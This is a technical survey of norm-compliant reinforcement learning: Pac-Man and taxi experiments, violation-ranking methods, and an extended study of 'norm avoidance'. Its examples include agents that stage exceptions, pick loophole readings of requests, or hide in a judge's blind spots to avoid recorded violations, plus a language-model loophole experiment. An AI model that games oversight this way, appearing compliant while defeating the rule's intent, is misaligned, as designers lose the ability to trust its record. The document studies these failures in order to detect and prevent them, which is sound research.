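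Neufeld proves that the size of the punishment does not affect which policies have the fewest violations, since changing it multiplies every $Q_V$ by the same factor. An agent that ranks avoiding violations above reward can therefore use either −1 or −1,000. The size does matter for an agent that uses a weighted sum, because it changes the balance between violations and reward.

The ranking can still be wrong if the agent discounts future violations. With a discount factor of 0.9, a violation that is certain to happen ten steps from now counts as only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 of a violation, so the agent would choose it over a 40 per cent chance of a violation now. Alcaraz therefore recommends no discounting for $Q_V$ in tasks that end.

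### The Pac-Man experiments

Neufeld tested the filter and the learned signal on a small version of Pac-Man, a 5 × 3 grid with 11 food pellets, one ghost and one power pellet. Winning adds 500 points, losing subtracts 500, and each step subtracts 1. After eating the power pellet, Pac-Man can eat the ghost for 200 points. The only norms are that Pac-Man must be benevolent, that eating a person is not benevolent, and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. The theorem prover has to derive the ban on eating the ghost from these.

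Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

| Agent | Filter during test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | no | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Norm-guided | no | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Norm-guided | yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The norm-guided rows represent two agents, one using the weighted sum and the other the ranking, which learned the same policy and got identical results. When Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat the ghost, both went back to eating it as often as the ordinary agent, so suspending the norm changed what they learned.

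The filter alone stopped the violations, but the agent played badly because it had learned a strategy that relied on eating the ghost. With only the learned signal, the agent still played well but committed about one violation every seven games. Nearly all of these were avoidable, since the same agent with the filter on ate only one ghost in 1,000 games, when it collided with the ghost just as it reached the power pellet. Neufeld's proof that the ranking minimises violations assumes correct Q-values, and the agent evidently had not learned these after 9,000 games on a 15-square grid.

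A larger maze with two ghosts had too many states for a table of Q-values, so Neufeld estimated them from features such as the number of ghosts nearby. After 300 training games, the ordinary agent ate 1.67 ghosts per game, the filtered one 0.043, the norm-guided one 0.034, and the norm-guided one with the filter 0.021. Neufeld suggests that the filtered agent sometimes got trapped between two edible ghosts and had to eat one, and that the norm-guided agent had partly learned to avoid this.

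These norm-guided results come from the weighted sum. The agent that ranked violations first, with a threshold of 0, stayed in its starting position, where it could not violate anything. Moving carried a small risk of eating a ghost, which no number of points could make up for.

### Tolerance margins

A threshold below zero would get Pac-Man moving, but someone has to choose it, and Alcaraz calls the choice somewhat arbitrary. He instead proposes a margin $\delta$, which keeps every action whose $Q_V$ is within $\delta$ of the best. Suppose action $a$ has no expected violations and a reward of 10, $b$ has one violation and a reward of 20, and $c$ has 0.2 violations and a reward of 15. Under strict selection, the agent takes $a$. With $\delta = 0.3$, it keeps $a$ and $c$, then takes $c$ for its higher reward. The margin also prevents the agent from rejecting an action over a difference of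 0.001 caused only by estimation error.

However, an agent with a margin of 0.3 can still exceed 0.3 expected violations in total. The ordinary Q-learning update assumes that the agent will choose the best available $Q_V$ from the next step on, so the agent can use the whole margin again at every step. Ten choices like $c$ would lead to two expected violations, although each choice was within the margin.

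Alcaraz also suggests setting the margin automatically, for example at 10 per cent of the gap between the best and worst $Q_V$. In the example, the gap is 1 and the margin is 0.1, so the agent takes $a$. But adding a fourth action with ten expected violations increases the gap to 10 and the margin to 1, so the agent takes $b$, a full violation.

### Judges for several stakeholders

In Neufeld's system, one author writes all the norms. Alcaraz's judge, which draws on several stakeholders, is part of π-NoCCHIO. This system combines norm-guided learning with AJAR's judges and with Jiminy, an advisor developed by Liao and colleagues.

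Jiminy advises an agent on which actions it may take. It represents each stakeholder by an avatar, a set of rules that produces the arguments the stakeholder would make in a given situation. For a smart home, the stakeholders might be the family, the manufacturer and the legal system. If they disagree, Jiminy first checks whether the attacks between their arguments resolve the disagreement. If not, it combines their norms, since what one party knows may resolve another's dilemma. If both steps fail, it uses rules about the context to decide whose view prevails.

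π-NoCCHIO keeps the avatars and the argument graph but changes when the judge acts. Jiminy decides before the action, so it can recommend something that looks right and turns out badly. The judge in π-NoCCHIO looks at the state that the action led to. It builds one argument graph per norm and reports −1 for each violation, and the agent learns $Q_V$ from the total. If two norms conflict, the agent learns for itself which course leads to fewer violations.

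When two arguments attack each other, the judge lists, for each argument, the avatars that consider it relevant. If one avatar on the first list ranks above every avatar on the second, the judge deletes the attack on the first argument. Suppose the taxi company argues that a passenger is getting out, which would suspend the ban on stopping, and the police argue that the street is an emergency route. The two arguments attack each other. Because the police rank higher, the judge deletes the company's attack. The police's attack remains and defeats the passenger argument, so the ban applies.

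The number of supporters doesn't matter here. If the passenger, the company and the city council all supported the first argument, the police would still prevail. But a police avatar that models both sides of the question, and so lists both arguments as relevant, loses its power to decide it. Neither argument then has a supporter who outranks all of the other's supporters, so the tie remains and the judge records no violation.

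After training, the designer can remove the avatars from the agent, which keeps a manufacturer's trade secrets out of the product, and investigators can reconnect them after an accident. The agent's Q-values then reflect the norms and exceptions in force during training, so it can't follow a new norm. But Alcaraz gives each existing norm a switch that lets an operator force the norm on, force it off or leave it to the judge. The switches are part of the state, and the agent learns to respond to them because they are set at random during training. An attacker could use them too, so Alcaraz suggests giving the most sensitive norms no switch.

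### The taxi experiments

Alcaraz tested π-NoCCHIO on a 10 × 10 grid of road, pavement and wall. The taxi moves in four directions, slowly or fast. The penalty is 1 point for a slow step, 0.5 for a fast one and 10 for hitting a wall. The taxi can collect a passenger at a red spot on the road or at a black spot that counts as parking. Using the black spot carries a 5-point penalty because the customer has to get there. Delivering the passenger earns 100 points.

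There are three norms: no driving on the pavement, no speeding, and no stopping on the road. Taxis are exempt from the last, but being off duty or close to a parking space defeats the exemption. A taxi that is running late is exempt from the speeding norm when it has a passenger in the evening. The taxi company's avatar supplies the exemptions, and the police avatar supplies arguments that defeat them.

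Two agents, one with strict selection and one with a margin, each trained for 2 million steps. There were four versions of the task:

| Version | What is different | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | basic version; best reward without a violation is 79 | reward of 77 |
| Taxi-B | no time cost before the pickup; 50 points for a pickup, 45 at the black spot; best reward is 140.5 | reward of 140.5, no violations |
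| Taxi-C | the speeding norm randomly overrides its exception, with a probability of 10% | the agents comply when the override is on |
| Taxi-D | a new map with a shortcut over one pavement tile | the strict agent avoids the shortcut; the agent with $\delta = 1$ takes it |

In Taxi-A, the agent lost 2 points because it could not tell exactly when morning, when it is off duty, would turn into day, so it took a step back before the pickup. In Taxi-B, violations and reward at first fell together, as the agent learned to avoid the red spot and lost the points for pickups there. The reward rose again once it discovered the black spot. The agent reached the maximum partly by waiting for the evening, when it was allowed to speed. In Taxi-D, the agent with the margin earned more than the strict one at the price of one violation. (The thesis says that the strict agent "stayed on the pavement", apparently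 a slip for the road.)

These results show that an agent can learn from such a judge, including when exceptions depend on the time of day. They don't show that counting violations separately works better than a penalty, because both agents used the same judge and the same two Q-functions. They also don't test the ranking of stakeholders, because every attack in the three graphs goes one way, so there was never a tie for it to settle.

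Training took about ten minutes on a laptop. Alcaraz reports that computing the grounded extension of a much larger graph, with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks, takes 6 milliseconds. Doing this once per step would add more than three hours over 2 million steps. Writing the inputs takes more work, because a person has to supply the labels, the norms, every exception and every attack. Even the small taxi grid needed ten rules to turn facts into arguments.

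### When every action violates something

An agent that counts violations can still act when every option violates a norm, but its choice depends on how the judge counts. Neufeld's judge sends the same −1 whether an action violates one norm or several. Suppose a taxi must stop for an injured pedestrian and, if it doesn't stop, must call an ambulance. If it cannot stop, calling an ambulance and driving on without calling each get −1, because both violate the duty to stop. If driving on is quicker, the taxi drives on. Neufeld acknowledges this problem and suggests graded penalties.

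π-NoCCHIO adds up violations norm by norm, so calling the ambulance would count as one violation and driving on as two. But it also treats all norms as equally serious, at least in its basic form, and would break one rule against injuring people to avoid breaking two parking rules. Alcaraz mentions two remedies. The judge can report each norm separately, so that the agent can rank them, or it can give each norm a weight.

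Hatschka and colleagues explain when to rank duties by level and when to give them weights. In one of their examples, a mother has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child needs to go to hospital. The duty to the child belongs on a higher level, where no number of dinner appointments can outweigh it. If three lesser duties together matter as much as one greater duty, all four belong on the same level, with a weight of $k$ for each lesser duty and $3k$ for the greater. Their program filters Pac-Man's actions as the supervisor does, and they report similar performance with ethically preferable results.

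Another difficulty arises when norms conflict. If one norm outranks another, Neufeld's logic counts obeying the stronger one as full compliance. A parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital therefore receives no penalty, which seems right. But an agent that got itself into the conflict isn't penalised either, so it has no reason to avoid such conflicts.

### Restraining bolts

In 2019, De Giacomo and colleagues defined a restraining bolt as a set of logical formulas about an agent's behaviour over time, each with a reward for satisfying it. The name comes from a Star Wars device that keeps droids obedient. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan instead used formulas that describe violations, each with a punishment. Rewarding compliance causes trouble with conditional norms because an agent also complies with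 a norm whose condition never arises, so it could prolong its run just to keep collecting the reward.

The violation formula for "do $\alpha$ when $\beta$ holds" is $\Diamond(\beta \wedge \neg\alpha)$, meaning that at some point $\beta$ holds and the agent does not do $\alpha$. Other formulas cover exceptions, second-best duties and deadlines. A small automaton, similar to a reward machine, tracks each formula and resets after a violation so that it can detect the next one.

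The designer of these first bolts had to find the punishments by trial and error, which gets harder when some norms outrank others. Suppose violating the lower norm can gain the taxi 40 points, so the designer sets the punishment for it at 41. If obeying the higher norm can require violating the lower one three times and losing another 40 points of reward, the punishment for violating the higher norm must exceed 3 × 41 + 40 = 163. Each norm added below the higher one can raise this threshold.

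In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan replace the guesswork with an algorithm that calculates the punishments from the ranking. Each norm has its own Q-function. They prove that if every state offers an action that is best for all the norms at once, a policy exists that minimises the discounted number of violations of each norm. Where no such action exists, the ranking determines which norms take priority. The designer can also remove a norm after training by setting its weight to 0, without the retraining that the earlier bolts required.

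That algorithm works only for small problems. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) use neural networks and a Pac-Man maze of 5 × 18 squares, with 55 food pellets and two ghosts. They choose punishments by training agents with different values and comparing the results. They also give up strict ranking, because when some risk of violating the top norm is unavoidable, an agent may ignore its task and all lower norms to reduce that risk slightly. The earlier Pac-Man stayed in its corner for this reason. Under their "fuzzy" priority, a large improvement on a lower norm can justify a marginal loss on a higher one, and they report better overall performance.

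### A limit on the probability of violation

In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) have the designer state a constraint that includes a probability, such as "with probability at least 0.99, reach the goal without entering the pit". The algorithm then looks for the highest-reward policy that satisfies the constraint, using neither a penalty nor a ranking. In their example, a home-care robot gets more reward for finishing its tasks quickly, but on most days breakfast must follow the shower, and medication must follow breakfast except on fasting days. They argue that engineers can often derive the probability from the failure rates of components, which would make it less arbitrary than a threshold on $Q_V$.

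A hypothetical choice between three policies shows how the methods differ. Waiting earns no points and has no chance of a violation. A careful route earns 100 points with a 0.1 per cent chance of a violation, and a shortcut earns 120 points with a 5 per cent chance.

| Method | Choice |
|---|---|
| Violations ranked first, threshold of 0 | wait |
| Violations ranked first, margin of 0.01 | careful route |
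| Probability of a violation at most 1% | careful route |
| Penalty of 100 per violation | shortcut |
| Penalty of 1,000 per violation | careful route |
| Penalty of 200,000 per violation | wait |

Any penalty between about 410 and 100,000 makes the agent take the careful route, so a penalty can work well here even if the designer knows the right size only roughly. A very large penalty paralyses the agent, as strict ranking does.

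The probability limit avoids both mistakes, but Makarova and Abbas guarantee only a local optimum, meaning a policy that their improvement steps cannot improve further. They illustrate the method on small sample problems. Alcaraz objects that the agent must store what each action leads to in each state, which is unrealistic in large environments. Makarova and Abbas's method also does not yet handle conflicts between norms. If the shortcut were the only policy available, the problem would have no solution within the 1 per cent limit, whereas an agent that puts avoiding violations first would take the shortcut as the least bad option.

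## How an exception becomes a loophole

Fines, rankings and probability limits apply only to violations, and an act that an exception covers is not a violation. An exception therefore creates a set of states in which none of these measures applies to an otherwise forbidden act. An agent that can deliberately enter those states can gain the benefit of the act without committing a violation.

### When triggering an exception pays

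Suppose an agent gains $b$ points from a forbidden act and loses $c$ points by bringing about a state where an exception applies. Triggering the exception and then acting earns it $b - c$ points, so the agent gains whenever $b$ is greater than $c$. With $b = 200$ and $c = 30$, it gains 170 points and the judge records no violation.

| Option | Violations | Reward with no fine | Fine of 100 | Fine of 1,000 |
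|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the act alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act straight away | 1 | 200 | 100 | −800 |
| Trigger the exception, then act | 0 | 170 | 170 | 170 |

Any fine above 30 points stops the agent from openly violating the rule, but the agent still performs the act under the exception, however large the fine. A designer who raises the fine and sees the violations disappear may only have moved the behaviour under the exception.

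Ranking violations ahead of reward has the same weakness. Lexicographic selection first rules out acting straight away, because that leads to a violation. It then picks whichever remaining option earns more reward, which is triggering the exception.

The reason lies in how the judge computes a violation. Alcaraz writes the signal for a norm as

$$V = \min(0,\; C - D)$$

where $C$ is −1 if the agent acts against the norm and 0 if it complies, and $D$ is −1 if the norm is defeated and 0 if it is in force. Acting straight away gives −1 − 0 = −1. Acting under an exception gives −1 − (−1) = 0. The value of $D$ depends only on whether the norm is defeated, so an emergency that befell the agent and one that it staged both produce a 0.

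The agent doesn't have to understand any of this. It may find the exception by accident during training, collect the 200 points, and raise its Q-values for the actions that led there, as the bicycle did for positions further back along the road. Discounting makes distant exceptions less attractive. If the agent gives up $c$ points now and gains $b$ after $k$ steps, the condition becomes $\gamma^k b > c$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an exception that takes ten steps to set up is worth about 70 points, more than the 30 the agent gives up, while one that takes twenty steps is worth only about 24.

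Some exceptions continue to apply after something has triggered them. The agent then loses $c$ once and gains $b$ each time it acts. If $c$ is 500 points and $b$ is 200, the agent ends up 300 points behind if it acts once, but 100 points ahead if it acts three times.

### Pac-Man and the ghosts

Alcaraz illustrates the problem with a "vegan" Pac-Man that must not eat ghosts, and attributes the example to Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues' *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022). The one exception is that, to protect itself, Pac-Man may eat an orange ghost that is next to it. Eating a ghost also earns points, so Pac-Man has a reason to walk up to orange ghosts, although the exception was meant as a last resort. At 200 points per ghost and a loss of 1 point per move, Pac-Man could take up to 199 moves to reach one and still gain points.

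This argument about incentives is sound, but Neufeld and colleagues did not observe the effect in that paper. None of the eight sets of norms they tested contains the orange-ghost exception. Two contain other exceptions that could reward Pac-Man for getting into trouble, and the tests of those two come closest to measuring the effect.

The game takes place in a maze of 20 × 11 squares with 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, that move at random. The normative supervisor filters Pac-Man's moves, so Pac-Man breaks the ban only when no permitted action is left, which nearly always means that it is standing in a corridor or corner with an edible ghost on each side. The two exceptions take effect after that first violation:

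- Under "all or nothing", Pac-Man may eat any ghost for the rest of the game.
- Under "switch", it may eat only ghosts of the same colour as the first.

Both are defeaters, and the supervisor has to keep a record of the first violation so that they stay active. Each agent trained for 250 games and then played 1,000 test games.

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Violations | Ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
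| Plain ban | 90.7% | 1,209.86 | about 43 | 43 |
| All or nothing | 91.4% | 1,231.70 | 55 | 97 |
| Switch | 90.6% | 1,215.83 | 57 | 68 |

(The violation count for the plain ban assumes that each ghost eaten was one violation.)

Pac-Man used the exceptions once they applied. It ate 42 of its 97 ghosts without penalty under "all or nothing", and 11 of 68 under "switch". On average, a first violation under "all or nothing" led Pac-Man to eat another 0.76 ghosts, worth about 150 points.

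It is less clear that Pac-Man sought out the exceptions. Neufeld and colleagues report a significantly higher rate of violations than under the plain ban. They say the points from free ghosts affected what the agent learned, so that it got itself trapped more often. If so, the agent was creating the necessity that excused its violations. But the evidence is weak because the counts are small. The gaps of 12 and 14 violations have a standard error of about 10, so they could easily be due to chance.

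These exceptions also differ from the one in Alcaraz's retelling because an agent has to commit one recorded violation to trigger them. An agent that puts avoiding violations first therefore has a reason to avoid these exceptions, but it would have no comparable reason to avoid an orange ghost.

Alcaraz has better evidence from his own experiments. He first noticed norm avoidance while testing π-NoCCHIO, and the taxi that waited until evening to speed is one example. He also cites later work by Neufeld in which an agent violated norms in deadlocks it could have avoided.

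### A definition of norm avoidance

Alcaraz offers a preliminary definition for agents that learn by reinforcement. It applies to a single transition, in which the agent takes an action in one state and arrives in another. The transition is a candidate for norm avoidance if a norm is defeated and the agent acts against it. Two conditions then serve as excuses:

1. External causes defeated the norm, and the agent has no other path to its goal that complies with the norm.
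2. The norm was defeated on a fully compliant path to one of the agent's goals, and no other compliant path would have left the norm in force.

A goal here is a state that the designer has labelled as achieving one of the agent's objectives.

As printed, the definition makes a transition norm avoidant if "at least one" of these conditions is not met, so an agent would need both excuses. This is probably a slip. In one of Alcaraz's own cases, which he marks as correct behaviour, a car drives on the pavement because an obstacle blocks the whole road and there is no other route. The car has the first excuse but not the second, because it did not defeat the norm on the way to some other goal. The definition fits this case if either excuse is enough.

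His everyday example is the Covid-19 lockdowns, when dog adoptions rose worldwide, partly, he suggests, because people wanted a way around the restrictions on going out. Consider three people who are walking a dog during a lockdown:

- The first already had the dog. The lockdown came later, so this owner did nothing to get around it, and has the first excuse as long as the dog can't get its exercise at home. Read strictly, the definition might deny that excuse to an owner with a large garden, although Alcaraz sees no problem with existing owners going for walks.
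- The second adopted a dog during the lockdown because they wanted one. Having a dog is a goal in its own right, adopting one breaks no rule, and nobody can have a dog without the exception applying to them. This is the second excuse.
- The third adopted a dog in order to go out. This person brought about the exception, so the first excuse fails. The second fails too, because the only goal is to be outside, and the path to it goes against the norm.

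The second and third people do the same things and differ only in their goals. People can lie about their goals, which is one reason Alcaraz thinks norm avoidance is hard or impossible to prevent among humans. A law against lockdown adoptions would also stop people who wanted a dog anyway.

The designer of an artificial agent can look up its list of goals. This makes the definition usable, but the result of applying it then depends on that list. If the designer labels "has a dog" as an objective, the second excuse applies to the third person's behaviour.

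Alcaraz goes further and says that artificial agents cannot have insincere or instrumental intentions. The claim about insincerity is plausible for an agent that only compares Q-values and makes no statements about its aims. The claim about instrumental intentions is harder to accept, at least if "instrumental" covers doing one thing for the sake of another. Walking up to an orange ghost earns nothing by itself, and Q-learning assigns it value only because of the 200 points that follow.

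### How it differs from reward hacking

Alcaraz treats norm avoidance and reward hacking as separate phenomena that can occur together or alone. In his account, an agent that hacks its reward fails at its task, like the bicycle that rode in circles and never reached its goal. An agent that avoids norms accomplishes its task, but in a way the designer did not expect. The Pac-Man that hunts orange ghosts, for example, may well win the game.

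The two overlap more than this suggests. The designer who bans eating ghosts wants fewer ghosts eaten and uses the violation count as a proxy for that. An agent that lowers the count while eating as many ghosts as before has hacked the proxy.

The distinction still helps in finding the problem. A designer can often discover reward hacking by checking whether the agent has done its job. An agent that avoids norms passes that check and has no violations on record. Counting non-compliance would point to a possible problem, but the count would include an ambulance on a real emergency call as well as a vehicle that staged its emergency. Alcaraz warns that the behaviour could therefore go unnoticed in training and cause harm after deployment.

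He also argues that other kinds of training are less exposed to this problem. If a constraint has no exceptions, the agent has none to trigger. Agents that learn from demonstrations should not learn to avoid norms if the demonstrators don't avoid them. The risk is highest when a designer starts with abstract norms, because it is hard to predict which behaviour will be optimal under them.

### Who controls the condition

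Deontic logicians discussed this kind of evasion in the 1990s, and Alcaraz credits them with the idea that an agent controls some states and not others. In the cottage regulations, for instance, the exception for cottages by the sea is hard to abuse because an owner can't change where the sea is.

Control comes in degrees. Let $p_0$ be the probability that the exception applies if the agent does nothing to bring it about, and $p_1$ the probability if it tries. Trying costs $c$, and the agent performs the act only if the exception applies. It then gains from trying if

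$$(p_1 - p_0)\,b > c$$

If the agent has no influence over the condition, the two probabilities are equal and trying only loses it points. If it has full control, the left side is $b$, as in the first example.

The formula also covers agents that select a condition without causing it, like the taxi that learns to favour sick passengers because it may speed with them on board. Suppose speeding earns it 5 points per trip, and 1% of passengers are ill on an ordinary street compared with 50% outside a hospital. Waiting outside the hospital earns the taxi an average of 0.49 × 5 = 2.45 extra points per trip, so it will do so if the detour loses it 2 points. The taxi hasn't made anyone ill, but healthy people elsewhere in the city find it harder to get a taxi.

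An agent can also time its act to suit a condition that it cannot influence. The taxi in Alcaraz's experiment could wait until evening to use the exception, and the only drawback was the delay.

Several agents can together control conditions that none of them controls alone. For example, suppose two trams may exceed the speed limit only when they are late. If each blocks a junction for the other, each runs late through a cause external to it, and each has the first excuse if no compliant route would get it to the next stop on time. Alcaraz says his approach covers only the case in which the agent itself defeated the norm, and leaves collaborative norm avoidance to future work.

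### Ways of exploiting an exception

The most direct way for an agent to exploit an exception is to cause the condition that triggers it. Alcaraz describes an autonomous tram that must keep to the speed limit unless it is behind schedule. The tram stays longer at a stop to pick up more passengers, which makes it late, and then speeds. If it had left on time, it would have arrived on time within the limit, but with fewer passengers. Because the delay itself earns reward, a designer who looked only at the reward for speeding would miss the tram's incentive to trigger the exception.

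A numerical threshold can make the condition very easy to meet. In another of Alcaraz's cases, buildings share a local pool of energy, and an agent may buy from the national grid only if it got less than the optimal amount from the pool. Any shortfall counts, however small, so the agent deliberately takes slightly less than it needs, buys energy while it is cheap, and stores it until prices rise. The energy left in the pool may go to waste. If the agent had left that energy for its neighbours, and the designer counted sharing as a goal, Alcaraz would accept the purchase, though he concedes that others may disagree.

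Income tax can give people a reason to keep each year's income from going over a threshold. Suppose the rate is 10 per cent on the first 50,000 of a year's income and 40 per cent on anything above that. Someone who earns 80,000 one year and 20,000 the next pays 17,000 and then 2,000. If they delay an invoice for 30,000 until the second year, they report 50,000 both times and pay 10,000 in total instead of 19,000, for the same work and the same total income. An agent rewarded for after-tax income under this schedule would gain 9,000 by learning to delay the invoice.

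The agent can also avoid activating the norm, so that it needs no exception. A ban on stopping on the road does not apply to a taxi that stops on the grass beside it, even if it gets in people's way just as much. In the Pac-Man experiments, Neufeld and colleagues also tested a "vegetarian" Pac-Man, which must not eat blue ghosts but may eat orange ones. In a preliminary run of 100 games, it ate one blue ghost without breaking any norm. Pac-Man and the ghost had entered the square with the power pellet at the same moment. The supervisor had checked the move beforehand, when the ghost was not yet edible, so no ban applied. The game then made the ghost edible before determining which ate the other. Pac-Man had not planned this, but any agent that learns to repeat it could earn 200 points.

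Finally, the agent can change what the facts count as without changing the facts themselves. Constitutive norms, which define what counts as what, make this possible. Someone who takes stock from a shop and calls it a free sample is denying that the act was theft, not disputing that theft is prohibited. An agent whose judge relies on fixed labels can do this only by finding an act that the labels misclassify. An agent that interprets its own instructions has much more freedom to reclassify what it does.

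### Language models and the word "some"

*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) tests this freedom with an everyday ambiguity. Someone who asks for "some" of your coins normally expects more than one, although one arguably satisfies the literal request. Linguists call this unspoken part of the message an implicature.

In the experiment, a language model has a number of objects and two instructions that pull in different directions. It must keep as many of the objects as possible, and it must comply when the user makes a request. The user then asks for some of them. The model can respond in three ways:

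- Giving more than one object is compliance.
- Giving none is non-compliance.
- Giving exactly one is a loophole, because the model reads "some" in the way that costs it least.

The experiment varies the number and value of the objects the model has, which include gold rings and sports cars. Models with more objects were expected to exploit the loophole less often. A separate measurement tests whether the model understands what the user meant, because handing over one object exploits the ambiguity only if the model knows that the user meant more than one. If it believes "some" means one, it has made a mistake.

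Some models misinterpreted the request in some examples but not in others, so a single trial is weak evidence of whether a given model will use a loophole.

This set-up differs from norm avoidance because the model has no exception to trigger, only a request with a convenient reading, and because the experimenters supply the motive by telling it to keep as much as it can. The results therefore show what models do when their instructions give them a reason to look for a loophole, but not whether training on a reward would teach a model to bring about an exception. Testing that would require a task in which the model has to act to make the exception apply.

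### Attacking the judge

An agent can also break the norm openly and interfere with what happens next. Boella and van der Torre, in *An Attacker Model for Normative Multi-agent Systems*, define an attacker as an agent that tries to profit from violating a norm. It may expect the violation to go undetected or unpunished, or the punishment to be smaller than the gain.

Their attacker has beliefs, desires and goals, and it models the normative system as another agent with desires and goals of its own. Before it acts, it works out how the system will respond:

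1. It considers a possible action and the effects of that action.
2. It predicts whether the system will count the action as a violation, and whether it will then impose a sanction.
3. It compares the predicted outcomes of its options and chooses the one that leaves its more important desires and goals satisfied.

In one formal example, an agent cannot satisfy a desire while doing its duty. Suppose it must share its disk space but wants to install software there. It dislikes the sanction for not sharing more than it wants the software, so it shares the space. If it could stop the system from recognising the violation, it would no longer predict a sanction, and the same preferences would lead it to install the software.

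Boella and van der Torre therefore include the system's abilities in their definition of an obligation. The system must have some way of recognising a violation and some way of imposing the sanction. An attacker can try to take away either:

- It can change its IP address so that an access-control system can no longer block it.
- It can connect through proxy servers, which makes blocking it so laborious that the system may not bother.
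- It can launch a denial-of-service attack, so that the system has to deal with that instead.
- It can become a member of parliament in a country where members are immune from punishment.

In the strangest of their examples, a second violation protects the agent from punishment for the first. If the second offence carries a milder sanction, and the system must deal with it first and will not then punish the agent again, the agent does better by breaking two rules than one.

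Parliamentary immunity comes closest to norm avoidance, because the agent acquires a status that changes how the rules apply to it. An immune agent that breaks a rule has still committed an offence, whereas an agent covered by an exception has not. But an agent that learns only from sanctions receives the same signal in both cases.

The same attacks could work on a program that acts as a judge. If a taxi stops where the sensors can't detect it, Alcaraz's judge records no violation. The cost-benefit condition applies here too, with $c$ as the cost of reaching the blind spot.

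Boella and van der Torre's attacker decides by reasoning about the system, but a learning agent could learn the same behaviour without modelling the judge. It only has to visit the blind spot by chance, earn its reward there without the usual −1, and update its Q-values.

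## Telling a found exception from a manufactured one

Counting violations cannot distinguish a real emergency from a staged one, because the count is 0 in both cases. Alcaraz therefore proposes giving the agent more signals, from which it can learn whether it caused the exception. The exception then excuses the agent only if the agent did not cause it, or caused it while legitimately pursuing another goal. *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025), presented at a conference on deontic logic, describes a range of approaches to the problem, and Alcaraz's thesis describes three methods in detail.

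### The extra signals

The designer adds a set of norms to the Markov decision process, along with three functions that label each step the agent takes. Two of them, $C$ and $D$, are used to compute the violation signal $V$. The function $C$ is −1 for non-compliance, and $D$ is −1 for a defeated norm. The third function, $G$, is 1 if the step achieves a given objective and 0 otherwise.

The agent learns separate Q-functions for compliance, defeat and violation under each norm, and one for each objective. If it can achieve a goal several times, the designer has to list a separate objective for each time, such as three objectives for three deliveries.

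The agent learns from experience where an action will lead and whether it will break a norm, because Alcaraz wants the method to need little expert knowledge.

The Q-function for reward, $Q_R$, uses the ordinary update. $Q_G$ adds up the goals still to come without discounting them, which works because every run ends. The other signals use a different update, where $x$ stands for $C$, $D$ or $V$ and $n$ is the norm:

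$$
Q_x(s,a,n) := Q_x(s,a,n) + \alpha\Big[\min\big(x(s,a,s',n),\ \max_{a'} Q_x(s',a',n)\big) - Q_x(s,a,n)\Big]
$$

This passes back the worst signal on the path ahead, assuming that from the next step on the agent chooses the action with the highest value under that same Q-function.

Summing the defeat signal would cause trouble because the signal repeats at every step while the norm stays defeated. Suppose an obstacle suspends a norm before a car sets off, and the car can take a route of three steps or one of seven. The sums would be −3 and −7, so the longer route would seem to cause more defeat, although the car did not cause the obstacle. Taking the worst value instead gives both routes −1.

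The drawback is that repeated non-compliance is penalised no more than a single instance. A car that has to drive over one tile of pavement gets −1 in $Q_C$ whether it covers one tile or ten. Alcaraz lets the designer use an ordinary sum for violations to limit their number or duration, but this does not cover non-compliance under an exception, which is not a violation.

### Responsibility for a defeat

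An agent is responsible for the defeat of norm $n$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ when another available action $x$ would have made the defeat less likely:

$$
\exists x \in A(s) \text{ such that } Q_D(s,x,n) > Q_D(s,a,n)
$$

where $A(s)$ is the set of actions available in $s$. If no action would have done better, the agent had no control over the defeat and is not responsible.

The function $D_r$ stores the result, −1 for responsible and 0 for not, for the rest of the run. The agent has to be able to observe this record, as with the hoarding countdown.

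A new signal, $C_\dagger$, counts non-compliance only if the agent is responsible for the defeat. It is −1 when $Q_C(s,a,n) < 0$ and $D_r = -1$, and 0 otherwise. The agent has to learn $Q_C$ and $Q_D$ before it can learn $Q_{C\dagger}$.

Suppose a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. It earns 10 points for leaving on time and keeping to the limit, 11 for leaving on time and speeding, and 14 for waiting for more passengers and then speeding. For now, we assume that speeding is its only option after waiting.

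Waiting makes the tram late, so $D = -1$ at that step. Speeding afterwards is non-compliance with a defeated norm, so $V = 0$. Passing the worst values back to the stop gives this table:

| Choice at the stop | $Q_V$ | $Q_D$ | $Q_C$ | Responsible? | $Q_{C\dagger}$ | $Q_R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave on time, keep to the limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 10 |
| Leave on time, speed | −1 | 0 | −1 | no | 0 | 11 |
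| Wait, then speed | 0 | −1 | −1 | yes | −1 | 14 |

An agent that checks only violations before reward rejects speeding on time and chooses to wait. If it also checks $Q_{C\dagger}$ before reward, it rejects waiting too and leaves on time for 10 points.

### Lex, Lex-C and Lex-O

Alcaraz's three methods all use lexicographic selection but rank different Q-functions. Here $\succ$ means "comes before", and each Q-value is the total over all norms or all objectives.

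| Method | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Lex | $Q_V \succ Q_{C\dagger} \succ Q_R$ |
| Lex-C ("compliant") | $Q_V \succ Q_{C\dagger} \succ Q_G \succ Q_C \succ Q_R$ |
| Lex-O ("opportunist") | $Q_V \succ Q_{C\ddagger} \succ Q_G \succ Q_C \succ Q_R$ |

Lex is the selection rule used for the tram above. It needs no goal labels, so the designer has less to specify. But if something external defeats a norm, $Q_{C\dagger}$ is 0 for every action, and Lex chooses by reward alone. A car facing a blocked road will then drive on the pavement whenever that is quicker than a detour.

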